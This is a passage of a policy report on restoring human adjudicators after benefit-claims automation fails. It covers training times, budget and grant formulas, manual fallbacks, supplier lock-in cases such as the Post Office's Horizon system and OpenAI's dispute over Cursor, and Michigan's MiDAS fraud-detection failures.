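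The queue may have removed another way for staff to learn. When a rater finds a mistake, the file often goes to a different processor, so the person who made the mistake never hears about it. Software that corrects a trainee's work without showing the correction could have the same effect.

California's entry-level queue was empty in 2020, which shows that an office can run out of cases suitable for beginners, whatever the cause. Claims staff could plausibly take longer to train once software decides the simple claims, but nobody appears to have measured this.

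An office could train beginners by reserving some simple claims for them, or by giving them closed files and comparing their decisions with the original ones. Reserving claims means paying people to do work the software could do. Using closed files doesn't delay any claimants, but a closed file contains only the evidence that someone else thought to collect, so trainees learn more about weighing evidence than about looking for what is missing.

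### Ways to shorten the wait

Rehiring former staff is the most obvious shortcut. If 20 experienced adjudicators returned to the hypothetical office on the first day, it would pass 200 after four years instead of five, and the returning staff could both decide claims and teach. They would still need to catch up on changes in the law. An office would also gain more from rehiring someone who took a buyout after 20 years than someone who left VA after 10 months and may have little skill to bring back.

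Agencies can also promote adjudicators from within. VA's acting under secretary for benefits told the inspector general that most raters had first worked as claims processors. An agency that automates the decisions but keeps its assessors can therefore train them as adjudicators faster than it could train outside hires, because they already know how to build a file.

Borrowing trained staff has helped less. SSA's federal processing centers take cases from overloaded state offices, but they handled only 4.8% of claims in 2025, up from less than 1% a decade earlier. Some state directors told the Social Security Advisory Board that these federal employees needed a lot of training and oversight from state staff, who were themselves short of time.

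Simpler rules could make the job faster to learn and each case faster to decide. In June 2024, SSA cut the period of a claimant's past work that examiners review from 15 years to five. State offices decided 15% more initial claims that fiscal year than the year before, but the change can't explain much of the increase, because it applied only in the last few months of the year and the number of experienced examiners had also risen. Simplifying rules can also change who gets benefits, because some of the complexity exists to separate people who qualify from people who don't.

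One way AI could help is by taking over a difficult part of the job, so that new examiners have less to learn. The inspector general recommended that SSA consider this for the five-step analysis of whether a claimant's skills would transfer to another job, and SSA agreed. But if the software later failed, the agency would have examiners who had never learned to do the analysis.

AI could also act as a tutor. AFGE complains that VA's web course for raters is mostly listening and never tests their understanding, and that outside recruits don't see the claims system until the course ends. A tutor that gave each trainee practice files and explained mistakes would address the first two complaints and free some experienced staff for casework. The trials with programmers and writers suggest that the tutor would have to make trainees do the work themselves. An agency could test whether the tutor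 shortens training by giving it to half of a class and comparing how many months each half took to decide claims alone.

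## Why does the money for the posts not come back by itself?

An agency has to pay new adjudicators while they learn. If it cut the posts for automation, it no longer has that money and has to ask for it again.

### Last year's figure

Suppose an agency spends $50 million a year on claims staff. It installs software, cuts posts and spends $30 million the following year. When the software fails, the agency asks for $50 million again. The budget office compares that request with the current $30 million and treats the extra $20 million as new spending. That $20 million has to compete with every other new proposal, although it would only restore the old level of spending.

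The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described this habit in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964). Nobody has time to review every program from scratch each year, so officials take most of last year's spending for granted and argue about the changes. Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky tested the idea on 56 American agencies in "A Theory of the Budgetary Process" (1966) and found that simple rules, such as asking for a fixed percentage more than last year, matched most of the agencies' budgets well. If its budget rose 3% a year, the agency in the example would need 18 years to get back to $50 million, and by then inflation would have reduced the number of people that sum could pay.

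The same habit protected the posts before the cut, because anyone who wanted to remove them had to argue for a change, but afterwards anyone who wants them back has to do so.

Meanwhile, the $20 million has gone elsewhere, perhaps to the software, a tax cut or another program whose staff and clients would notice its loss. The officials and ministers who announced the saving would have to explain why it didn't last. In Michigan, for example, officials said that 432 layoffs at the unemployment agency in 2012 would save $35 million a year, the Associated Press (2012) reported. A reversal would mostly help future claimants, who don't yet know that they will need an adjudicator. After a scandal, though, the victims can describe what happened to them, and a minister may have more to lose by refusing the money.

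### Grants that follow the claims

American unemployment agencies face a further obstacle because federal grants cover most of their running costs. Employers pay a federal payroll tax, usually up to $42 per worker a year. Congress decides how much of the revenue to release for administration, and the Department of Labor divides that sum among the states. States can't cover a shortfall in the grant with the payroll taxes that finance benefits, as the Congressional Research Service's *Funding the State Administration of Unemployment Compensation (UC) Benefits* (2024) explains, so they need other state money.

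The U.S. Department of Labor divides the grants using the average number of minutes each state's staff spent on a task, such as a determination or an appeal, over three past years. It multiplies that average by the number of tasks it expects. *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 15-25* (2025) sets out the department's planning targets for 2026, which use times from 2022 to 2024. At those times, the work would take 16,228 staff years, but the expected money covered only 12,558. The department therefore allowed most states less time per task than they had taken, generally with the largest reductions for the slowest states and some relief for small ones.

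A state that goes back from software to people becomes slower by this measure. Suppose its adjudicators spend 60 minutes on each determination until the end of 2026. From 2027, software cuts that to 20 minutes of staff time. The software fails, and from 2030 people again spend 60 minutes. Before any reductions, and if federal money pays for all the hours, the formula would work like this:

| Fiscal year | Minutes spent | Minutes the formula counts |
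|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20 | 60 |
| 2029 | 20 | 47 |
| 2030 | 60 | 33 |
| 2031 | 60 | 20 |
| 2032 | 60 | 33 |
| 2033 | 60 | 47 |
| 2034 | 60 | 60 |

The state gets the least credit in 2031, a year after the people return, and full credit only in 2034. Reversing the change sooner would have cost the state much less. If people had taken over again in 2028, after one year of software, the counted time would never have fallen below 47 minutes.

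The state can't shorten the wait by paying for the extra 40 minutes itself. The department doesn't count hours paid for with state money, so the counted time would stay at 20 minutes for as long as the state covered the difference. For the hours to count, the state would have to pay for them from its federal grant and spend less on other unemployment work. *Unemployment Insurance Administrative Costs Study* (Needels, Hock and colleagues, 2026) found that the department does not use states' forecasts of changing costs when it divides the money or prepares its request to Congress, although the Congressional Research Service describes the federal model as letting states justify extra resources.

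The department also limits how quickly a grant can change. For 2026, no state's basic grant could rise by more than 6.08% or fall by more than 5%. If the same limits applied every year, a grant of $30 million would take nine years to reach $50 million, and one of $50 million would take ten years to fall to $30 million. A state that cuts adjudicators therefore has some time to reverse the decision before it loses much of the grant, provided it hasn't committed the money to something else. Determinations are also only one of six activities in the formula, so a real state's grant would change less than the table shows.

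Extra money is available during the year, but it depends on the number of claims. If a court orders people to review every determination, each claim takes longer, while the number of claims may stay the same. A wave of appeals could bring in some extra money. The larger reserve that Congress sets aside for recessions becomes available only when the average number of people claiming each week passes 3.075 million, and the forecast behind the 2026 targets was 1.9 million.

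The U.S. Department of Labor also cannot give one state a larger grant without giving others less, unless Congress raises the total. Congress provided about $2.76 billion for state administration in both 2025 and 2026, and the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests the same amount. Asking for more may not help. For 2024, the administration requested $3.51 billion for a broader category that includes help with finding work, and Congress approved $3.14 billion.

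State agencies have long complained that the total is too low. NASWA's *State Workforce Agency Appropriations Priorities* (2026), a letter to Congress from the agencies' national association, claims that funding has failed to meet the need since 2009, though the association is asking for money for its members. From 2002 to 2023, federal funding fell short of the states' recorded costs by only 0.5% to 3.6%, depending on whether one-time grants count, but those records can understate the need. States can't spend money they don't have, and Needels and colleagues point out that the records omit posts that states left empty. A state that cut 40 adjudicators and never got them back could therefore show no shortfall.

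States can add their own money, and seven of the eight states where Needels and colleagues interviewed administrators did so. Administrators in four states wanted more state money but couldn't get it or were reluctant to ask, partly because people in their states saw administration as a federal responsibility.

One rule favors software over staff. Under the 2026 planning rules, states had until the end of December 2026 to commit their grants for ordinary running costs, but until September 2028 if they spent the money on automation. An agency with money left over could save it for a new system more easily than for next year's salaries. Congress has since given states longer to use leftover money for running costs. The Department of Labor expects this to give them a little more flexibility.

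### Money for workers but not for employees

Australian agencies had a different problem, because the government limited how many people they could employ. From its 2015 budget, the government committed to keeping average staffing across its civilian agencies at or below the 2006–07 level of 167,596. This figure averages the number of employees over the year, with part-timers counted in proportion to their hours. It excludes contractors and labour-hire workers, whom a private firm employs and supplies to an agency.

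An agency with a cap on staff numbers could have the money to pay more assessors and still be unable to employ them. It could hire the same people through a firm, and they might do the work just as well, but the agency could lose their experience when the contract ended. In its 2017 study of the costs of the National Disability Insurance Scheme, Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended removing the staffing cap at the agency that decides what support disabled people receive.

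A government audit of employment, published in 2023, counted the equivalent of nearly 54,000 full-time outside workers in 2021–22, at a cost of A$20.8 billion. The cap can't explain all of them, because agencies also hire contractors for short projects and for technical skills they lack. A count for one year also doesn't show how many of these workers would have been employees without the cap.

A new Labor government abolished the cap in its October 2022 budget. This was almost three years after the previous government had stopped relying on Robodebt's averaging method, and before Services Australia's large recruitment of 2023. Abolishing the cap allowed agencies to hire employees, but they still needed the money to pay them.

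### Temporary money buys temporary competence

Governments often respond to a failure with emergency money, which runs out after a year or two. Agencies can't promise permanent jobs with temporary money, so they hire limited-term staff.

The U.S. Department of Labor is offering states money for January 2026 to June 2027 to finish work left over from the pandemic benefit programs, including any backlogs. If a state used the 18 months of funding to hire an adjudicator, and needed three months to recruit and twelve to train, it would get three months of work at full speed for 15 months' salary. A permanent adjudicator who started after the same delay and stayed until the end of the fifth year would work 45 months at full speed for 57 months' salary. The real difference is smaller because trainees decide some cases while they learn, but limited-term staff have good reason to look for another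 job before the money runs out, which would make it larger. The calculation assumes that they stay until the funding ends, and doesn't establish how often people leave just as they become proficient.

Rhode Island ran out of temporary federal money while it still had plenty of unemployment claims. In 2012, after spending its stimulus funds, it laid off 65 unemployment workers, most of them on temporary assignments. The state's unemployment rate was 10.9%, the second highest in the country. Keeping the workers for another year would have cost $4.6 million, or about $71,000 each, according to CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012). California also lost federal support, but it moved unemployment workers to disability insurance and tax processing. California could have called those workers back, though their skills might have faded by then.

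Temporary money can also end early. According to OpenOMB's *State Unemployment Insurance and Employment Service Operations*, the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 provided $2 billion to fight fraud in unemployment insurance, improve access and pay benefits on time. The Department of Labor terminated grants from this money in May 2025. Even a grant that lasts its full term may not relieve existing staff much. Administrators in four of the eight states told Needels and colleagues that one-time grants had historically come with tighter restrictions and extra duties.

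However, states that received more federal money relative to their costs, counting one-time grants, performed better on average between 2002 and 2023. The link disappears when only annual grants are counted. This correlation does not show that the one-time grants caused the better performance, but it is a reason not to dismiss them. They suit temporary work, such as clearing a backlog, especially if the agency can hire former adjudicators who need little training.

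### How fast, how much and for how long

Legislatures do sometimes restore a lot of money at once. In "Policy Punctuations" (1998), Jones, Baumgartner and True examined American federal budgets from 1947 to 1995. Most year-to-year changes were small, as Wildavsky would have expected, but very large ones were more common than a bell curve would predict. An agency that asks for its posts back after a scandal may be doing so in one of these unusual years.

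In April 2014, reports emerged that veterans had died while waiting for appointments at the veterans' hospital in Phoenix. Congress responded quickly, and by August it had passed a law that included $5 billion for medical staff and buildings. But an NPR investigation in 2017 found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had hired about as many people as it would have been expected to hire without the extra money.

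Large funding increases can also be short-lived. In 2022, Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service almost $80 billion over ten years, after the tax agency had spent a decade losing funding and staff. By March 2025, Congress had cancelled more than half of it. The federal account that pays for unemployment administration and some job-search services rose from $3.34 billion in 2019 to $5.49 billion in 2020, then fell to $3.71 billion by 2022, losing about five-sixths of the increase. Some of that drop made sense because far fewer people were claiming benefits, but it left states little time to turn recruits into experienced staff.

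These cases are well known partly because the sums were so large, so they probably exaggerate how much a typical agency gets back. None involved posts cut for automation. They suggest that an agency can get money back within months of a public failure, but that keeping it is often harder.

The VA's claims offices, which grew quickly after the 2022 law on toxic exposure, had more secure funding. The law's new entitlements gave Congress a continuing reason to pay for claims staff. It also set up a separate fund for the added costs, outside the ordinary limits on annual spending, so the new posts did not have to compete with the department's other programs in the usual way.

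## What can an office fall back on if the software or its supplier has to go?

Even if an agency wins back the money for its adjudicators and hires good ones, they need files they can read, a form for the determination and the legal power to sign it when the software is switched off. An office can lose these parts of its manual fallback without anyone deciding to give them up.

### What manual work needs

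Without software, an office would need everything in the left-hand column to decide, for example, the claim of the Colorado worker who quit after a pay cut.

| What manual work needs | How an office loses it |
|---|---|
| Written procedures | The law changes, the supplier updates the software, and nobody updates the manual |
| Forms and notices | The current wording exists only as templates inside the software |
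| Readable case records | The file becomes a set of codes that only the software can put together |
| Access to data | Wage records arrive through an automatic link, and nobody knows another way to request them |
| Office space | The agency gives up the floor where the staff sat |
| Legal authority | Staff delegations lapse, or no longer cover this kind of decision |
| Rehearsed staff | People who knew the manual routine leave, and their successors never practise it |

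Most of these losses are sensible savings while the software works. Updating a manual that nobody opens and renting empty desks both look like waste, though remote work has made the desks less important.

Some losses take longer to repair than others. An office can redesign a form in a week, but rewriting the manual might take months because someone has to find out which rules the software has been applying. Some records can't be recovered. If the software asked a worker to pick her reason for leaving from a menu, the file might hold a code for "pay" and nothing about whether she objected to the pay cut. An adjudicator who takes over the case six months later has to ask her and the employer again, and by then both will remember less.

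When staff take over decisions from software, an office can easily overlook whether they have the legal authority to make them. Australian social security law lets the head of the department arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. An employee who takes them over needs a delegation that covers them. An agency can issue one quickly, but if it forgets, claimants may be able to challenge the decisions staff made without one.

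### When switching off one function stops the others

Claims software usually decides claims and also carries out the steps that follow. Once it has a determination, it may print the notice, start the appeal period, release the payment and charge the benefits to the employer's account, which can raise the employer's tax. If the agency switches off only the function that decides claims, the other functions have no result to act on. Even if an adjudicator wrote a correct determination on paper, the worker would get no money until someone entered it in a form the system accepts.

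Staff may not even know which functions they depend on, as the Finnish accountants at AccComp discovered after their program was gone.

Reversal is much easier if the system's designers kept decisions separate from records, notices and payments. The agency can then stop the automatic decisions and have adjudicators enter their own on the same screens. It needs adjudicators with the legal authority to decide, but not paper forms or a second set of files. A full manual fallback matters when the whole system must be removed or nobody can separate its parts.

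### Three returns to manual work

In May 2021, criminals encrypted 80% of the computer systems of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service. Hospital staff went back to pen and paper, according to a briefing by HHS, the American health department, which drew on PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). The Stack reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy, and the HSE had almost no written plans for recovering from an attack of that size.

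Ireland's health service, the HSE, took 130 days to restore service after a cyber attack, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) by the Comptroller and Auditor General, the state auditor. Recovery would probably have taken considerably longer if the attackers had not posted a link to the decryption key after six days. The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds* reports that the parts of the service best able to keep going were those that still relied on paper records.

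The Irish attack is evidence about records and plans, not about staffing cuts, because doctors and nurses still had their jobs and clinical skills. They also expected the computers to come back. Most claims can wait longer than a cancer patient can, but new ones keep arriving. If the hypothetical office with ten adjudicators left and 1,000 new disputed claims a week lost its software for 130 days, nearly 15,000 people would be waiting at the end, and staff would have about 3,700 paper determinations to enter. These figures generously assume that staff would work as fast on paper as on screen.

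Ukraine's electricity companies recovered much faster. In December 2015, hackers took over several regional companies' control systems and cut the power. They also disabled a backup power supply for the telephone system, which made it harder for staff to coordinate. The companies sent engineers to operate the substations by hand and restored power in six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025). SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, put the time at three to six hours and warned that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to do the same.

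*Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, by the security firm Dragos, argues that the engineers succeeded largely because they still knew how to run the grid manually. The companies then went without their automation for almost a year. Dragos sells security to utilities, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its explanation fits the other accounts.

The year without automation is the closer comparison for claims work, because a claims office would also need enough people to keep working by hand long after the emergency. The six hours are a poor guide because adjudicators decide claims one at a time, whereas an engineer can restore power to many homes by closing one circuit breaker.

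The US Navy restored a manual skill, celestial navigation, before it needed it. Navigators use a sextant to measure the height of the sun or stars and work out the ship's position from that. The Naval Academy dropped the requirement to learn it in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation had made it seem unnecessary. The Capital Gazette, an Annapolis newspaper, reported in 2015 that the academy was teaching it again, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellite signals or the ship's computers. The Navy had also ended fleet-wide training in 2006 and brought it back for ships' navigators in 2011.

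When the Navy resumed lessons in celestial navigation, it could draw on knowledge that others had preserved. The U.S. Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the method, and the stars and the mathematics had not changed. A claims office would find a revival harder, because benefit law changes often, so old manuals go out of date, and because it needs more adjudicators than a ship needs navigators. The Navy's lessons show that an organisation can revive a skill, but not that its crews could cross an ocean with it. A claims office would have to rehearse on real files to show that its staff could work without the software.

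### When only the supplier can change the system

An agency may want to keep its software but change it, for example so that every disputed claim goes to a person. If the supplier owns the code, the agency has to request the change, wait for a quote and pay, and it may have no other firm to ask. If the supplier stores the claims in its own data format, the agency needs the supplier's help to move them elsewhere.

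The agency also needs people who understand the system well enough to judge the quotation. Those people may have left, or gone to work for the supplier. When the contract is about to expire and no replacement is ready, the agency has little choice but to extend it. Michigan's MiDAS and Canada's Phoenix pay system both failed, but the two governments kept them running while arranging replacements.

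### The Post Office's attempts to leave Fujitsu

Britain's Post Office has been trying for years to replace Horizon, the system its branches have used since 1999 to record sales and keep accounts. Horizon, run by the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, showed shortfalls that did not exist, and prosecutors wrongly charged more than 900 of the subpostmasters who ran branches. In 2019, the High Court found that the system contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a material risk that they had caused shortfalls, according to The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year*.

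The Post Office planned to build a replacement in-house, New Branch IT, but the project missed its March 2025 target. The Post Office then abandoned it and sought outside suppliers, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. Meanwhile, the Post Office kept extending Fujitsu's contract a year at a time, though The Stack noted that it had tried several times to get out.

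The latest extension runs from April 2026 to March 2027 and costs an estimated £41 million before tax. The Post Office's official notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), explains why nobody else could take over in time. Horizon combines five systems, covering financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail, and uses outdated versions of programming languages. A sudden change of supplier could interrupt service, complicate the transfer of data and lose know-how. No product on the market met all the Post Office's needs without significant development.

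The extension includes £3 million to upgrade ageing components, but the Post Office still has to agree work orders with Fujitsu before the work can go ahead. The contract was worth about £847 million at signing and has grown to almost £2.5 billion over more than 25 years.

The Post Office had a legal reason to stress its dependence on its supplier. It used a rule that allows a contract extension without competition if technical or economic reasons prevent a change of supplier and a change would cause significant inconvenience or duplicate costs. The Stack found that an earlier notice used almost the same wording as the one before it. The repeated failures to leave are therefore stronger evidence of dependence than the stated reasons.

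A government spokesperson instead blamed past under-investment. The two explanations are hard to separate, because each year a customer puts off replacing a system, the system gets older and fewer people understand it. If under-investment was the main cause, though, a better-funded agency should find it easier to leave its supplier.

In 2026, the Post Office signed a contract with the consultancy Accenture to take over running Horizon, and a separate one with OneView Commerce for new branch software. The Post Office had delayed signing the second contract three times by 30 June, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026). OneView Commerce (2026) announced on 24 August that it had signed the £141 million deal and would introduce the software in phases.

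Horizon and Fujitsu are both still in place despite these contracts. Fujitsu will continue to support the system until the parties agree a timetable for its exit. The Post Office has warned that it may need Fujitsu for another six to twelve months after March 2027, and The London Economic cites BBC sources who thought the deal could run to 2028. Asian Trader reports that the handover involves moving knowledge, procedures and key people to Accenture. Accenture therefore needs some of the people who know Horizon as well as the code.

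A new supplier can also become hard to replace. The Stack's *Accenture wins competition-free £54m from Post Office* reports that the Post Office gave Accenture another contract without competition because it considered Accenture the only firm capable of the work. The contract is worth £54 million and covers back-office systems other than Horizon.

Fujitsu also maintains Britain's main police database, which dates from 1974. Its replacement was due in 2020, but the government is still paying to run the old and new systems side by side. The government asked suppliers for alternatives, got no response, and then extended Fujitsu's maintenance contract to March 2027 for £9.5 million (Clubic, *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système*, 2026). The replacement already works for some searches, but police organisations and connected systems still have to move over to it.

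Neither system decides benefit claims, and the Post Office was not trying to bring back staff. Its 11,500 branches also need a working connection to banks, whereas an adjudicator can decide a claim on paper if the records are readable. So Horizon is close to the worst case for leaving a supplier. A benefit agency with separate systems for records, decisions and payments could replace one without replacing all three.

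### AI that the provider can withdraw

An agency that buys AI as an online service faces the risk that the provider will withdraw it, whereas the Post Office's problem was that it could not leave its supplier. The model runs on the provider's computers. The agency sends a claim file over the internet and receives a summary or a draft determination, but never holds a copy of the model. Software installed on an agency's own machines can often keep running after the supplier stops supporting it, but an online model stops working as soon as the provider switches it off.

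A provider can retire an old model because newer ones are better or cheaper to run. It can also suspend a customer it thinks has broken its terms, or refuse to supply its next model. Replacing a retired model may change determinations even if the agency keeps the same instructions, because the new model may process the same evidence differently.

Users may have little to do with a supplier's decision to withdraw, as in a dispute over Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code with a choice of AI models. In August 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of the firm behind Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor, proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, and said it would not supply future models.

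OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explained that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, given its experience with Musk's companies. The proposed shutoff was 76 days after the announcement, the maximum notice the contract provided. A benefit agency with the same notice could not train a new disability examiner in time.

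The shutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build. The agreement covers the GPT-6 family, including the more capable Astra, and adds stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the financial terms and that OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind.

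The outcome offers some reassurance that commercial disputes end in a deal, but for more than two months customers had to plan for the possibility that this one would not. OpenAI also had reasons to keep Cursor, a large business partner. A small benefit agency would probably have less bargaining power, although a government could require longer notice in its contract.

### How easily could a rival model take over?

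When OpenAI decided to pull its models from Cursor, the tool already offered models from other companies. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic, though he had an interest in playing down the loss, as The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reports. Tom Brown, a co-founder of the rival AI company Anthropic, promised to keep adding computing capacity for its Claude models in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

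An AI supplier will not necessarily be as hard to replace as Fujitsu, the supplier of Horizon. Rival AI models accept instructions in ordinary language and can often do similar work, while Horizon's successor has to reproduce decades of custom functions. The four AI systems in the Colorado test were about equally accurate on complete cases, so an agency might have lost little by switching between them for those cases.

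The software around a model can be harder to replace than the model itself. Cursor users could have paid OpenAI directly and connected their own accounts for chat and some coding tasks. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), this would not have restored OpenAI models in autocomplete, automations or cloud agents. Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026) argues more broadly that users' instructions, tools and tests may work with only one provider, though it is commentary and does not measure how long a switch takes.

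For a claims office switching models, testing may take the most staff time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an office runs the old and new models on 1,000 closed files and they disagree on 150. Adjudicators spend two hours on each of those files, and on each of 100 files where the models agree, because both could be wrong. The review takes 500 hours, or less than three weeks for five adjudicators working full time. Fixing any problems the test reveals would take more time, but the switch would still be far faster than the Post Office's.

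A model from another supplier helps when a provider withdraws, but it doesn't satisfy a court order that a person decide each claim. It may also share the fault that made the agency abandon the old model. Switching between the Colorado systems, for example, would not have fixed their weakness on incomplete cases. To find such a fault before claimants do, the office needs adjudicators who can read the test files and recognise a wrong answer.

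## What happened when Michigan put people back into fraud decisions?

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided fraud cases on its own for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency from October 2013 to August 2015. The agency then put people back in charge of fraud decisions, but kept using MiDAS for other work for another decade.

The agency's 2012 layoffs had more than one cause, so they are not a clear case of a staffing cut made for automation, even though later accounts say that MiDAS replaced a third of the workforce.

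### What the agency cut, and why

In the summer of 2012 the agency had about 1,200 employees, including temporary workers hired during the recession, according to WNMU-FM's *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off*. It laid off 177 temporary workers at the end of August and scheduled layoffs of 255 permanent workers for 1 October. That left about 800 people, roughly 100 of them answering phones in Lansing, as Wyant reported in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*.

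Officials blamed the layoffs on federal funding, which had fallen because caseloads had halved since 2009. They also expected technology and online services to streamline the work, WNMU-FM reported. About four in ten of the people who lost their jobs were temporary recession staff, who would probably have left even without new software. But the agency still had too much work. In August it answered fewer than 10% of the more than one million calls to its customer service lines. One of the laid-off examiners had to call 15 times about his own unemployment claim.

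Bridge Magazine, a Michigan news outlet, wrote in 2017 that the agency had laid off a third of its workforce and that MiDAS had in essence replaced people. The fraction is about right if it includes temporary workers, since the 432 layoffs were 35% of an earlier workforce of 1,232 (the 432 plus the 800 who remained). Among permanent staff, the cut was about 24%. The same outlet, by then called Bridge Michigan, reported in 2020 that a state budget had cut more than 500 staff, though that figure may include posts that were already empty.

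The claim that MiDAS replaced these people is weaker. The agency had planned the system since 2010, when it listed lower operating costs as a priority in its request for bids, so managers could have cut jobs in anticipation. But MiDAS started deciding fraud cases a year after the layoffs, and those cases wouldn't have kept 432 people busy. The agency later reviewed 40,195 cases that MiDAS had decided on its own over 22 months. At ten hours a case and 150 working hours a month, about 120 people could have decided them all in that time. Each case would have had to take about 35 hours to occupy all 432.

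MiDAS also did other claims work, so it may have replaced more posts than this calculation suggests. Still, lower funding and a shrinking caseload probably explain much of the staffing cut, and scrapping MiDAS would not have restored that funding.

### How MiDAS found fraud without a person

Kevin Grifka, an electrician, lost his job in February 2014 and claimed benefits for a few months. According to a federal lawsuit, he had earned $9,407.13 earlier in the quarter and nothing after the layoff. MiDAS spread that sum over all 13 weeks, or about $724 a week, so he appeared to have worked while claiming benefits. Shortly before Christmas, he received a letter stating that he had committed fraud and owed nearly $13,000.

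MiDAS looked for mismatches like this one between what workers and employers reported. It then sent questions to the claimant's online account, often long after the person had stopped receiving benefits and had no reason to check it. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for accused claimants, told the Associated Press (2017) that many people therefore missed the chance to respond before MiDAS finalized the determination.

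A mismatch may show that someone received too much money, but fraud also requires intent. Lord said that MiDAS inferred intent from a form asking claimants why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. The system automatically treated anyone who chose the answer "I needed the money" as fraudulent. An adjudicator would have had to ask the worker and the employer what had happened.

Some of these descriptions come from lawyers suing the state, but appeal rulings support part of their account. In January 2015, a judge reversed one fraud finding because the claimant had faxed a form that MiDAS couldn't read. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes how staff had scanned the form into a separate document system.

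Michigan charged people it accused of fraud a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, and collected it from wages and tax refunds. Fraud cases rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014, partly because MiDAS also searched claims going back to 2007.

The human system had flaws too. Before MiDAS, auditors had complained that staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants of fraud. That hesitancy might have cost between $158 million and $278 million in overpayments over three years.

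### How many findings were wrong

The agency reviewed its fraud findings in stages. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) gives the first results, and the agency published the rest in 2017.

| Review | Who had handled the cases | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | MiDAS alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, interim | MiDAS with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
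| August 2017, final | MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | MiDAS with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The interim review covered about half of some 28,000 cases. The Associated Press reported that the agency had reversed about 44% of the cases reviewed, but *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the agency's own count as 6,872 reversals, or 47.5%.

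The well-known 93% therefore applies only to the first batch. It also measures mistaken findings of fraud, not of overpayment. In most of the reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone, according to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer could supply weekly figures, so some reversals reflect missing evidence rather than proof of innocence.

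The reversal rate was much lower when staff had been involved, though still very high at 44%. The difference doesn't show how much staff improved the decisions, because MiDAS may have referred different kinds of cases to them. In 72% of the interim reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a practice the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed. Better investigators would have made little difference if they still had to average wages this way.

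### The rule came back first

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically on 7 August 2015. After that, trained staff investigated and decided every fraud case, and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information, according to *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). MiDAS could still identify suspicious cases and keep the records, so staff didn't have to do everything by hand.

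The law took longer to change. By January 2017, a new state law barred the agency from finding a claimant guilty of fraud without human verification. It also cut the agency's look-back period from six years to three. A federal court settlement announced the following month made the agency's new practices binding.

The agency could have acted sooner. In April 2014, an administrative law judge threw out a fraud finding and blamed a glitch in MiDAS. Steve Gray, a law professor who represented claimants, said agency employees were also warning him that year about the computer's decisions. Auto-adjudication continued for more than 15 months after the judge's ruling. Most of the delay in restoring the rule came before officials accepted that they needed it.

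Restoring the rule for new cases did not help people whom MiDAS had already accused. Jason Doss, a Ford worker, was still losing a quarter of his pay in February 2017, 18 months after auto-adjudication ended. In January, a federal judge had ordered the state to suspend such collections within 45 days. The agency finished reviewing the old cases that August and was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action ended in a $20 million settlement in 2024, as Carr describes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

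### Did the staff come back too?

The agency's 2017 announcements describe new managers, more training and a new Investigations Division, but they don't give a headcount. The agency's later account of those years and Bridge Michigan's account don't give one either. Without staffing figures for 2015 to 2019, there is no way to tell whether Michigan refilled any of the 432 posts before the pandemic.

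Judging by the caseload, fraud work may not have needed many more people. The agency opened 4,506 investigations in 2018 and 7,782 in 2019, according to its response to state auditors, *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023). These figures are not strictly comparable with the 23,385 cases of 2014, which were fraud cases recorded in federal data rather than investigations. But much of the earlier workload consisted of accusations that a person would probably never have made. Once the agency stopped producing them automatically, it could return decisions to people without needing enough staff to decide 20,000 cases a year.

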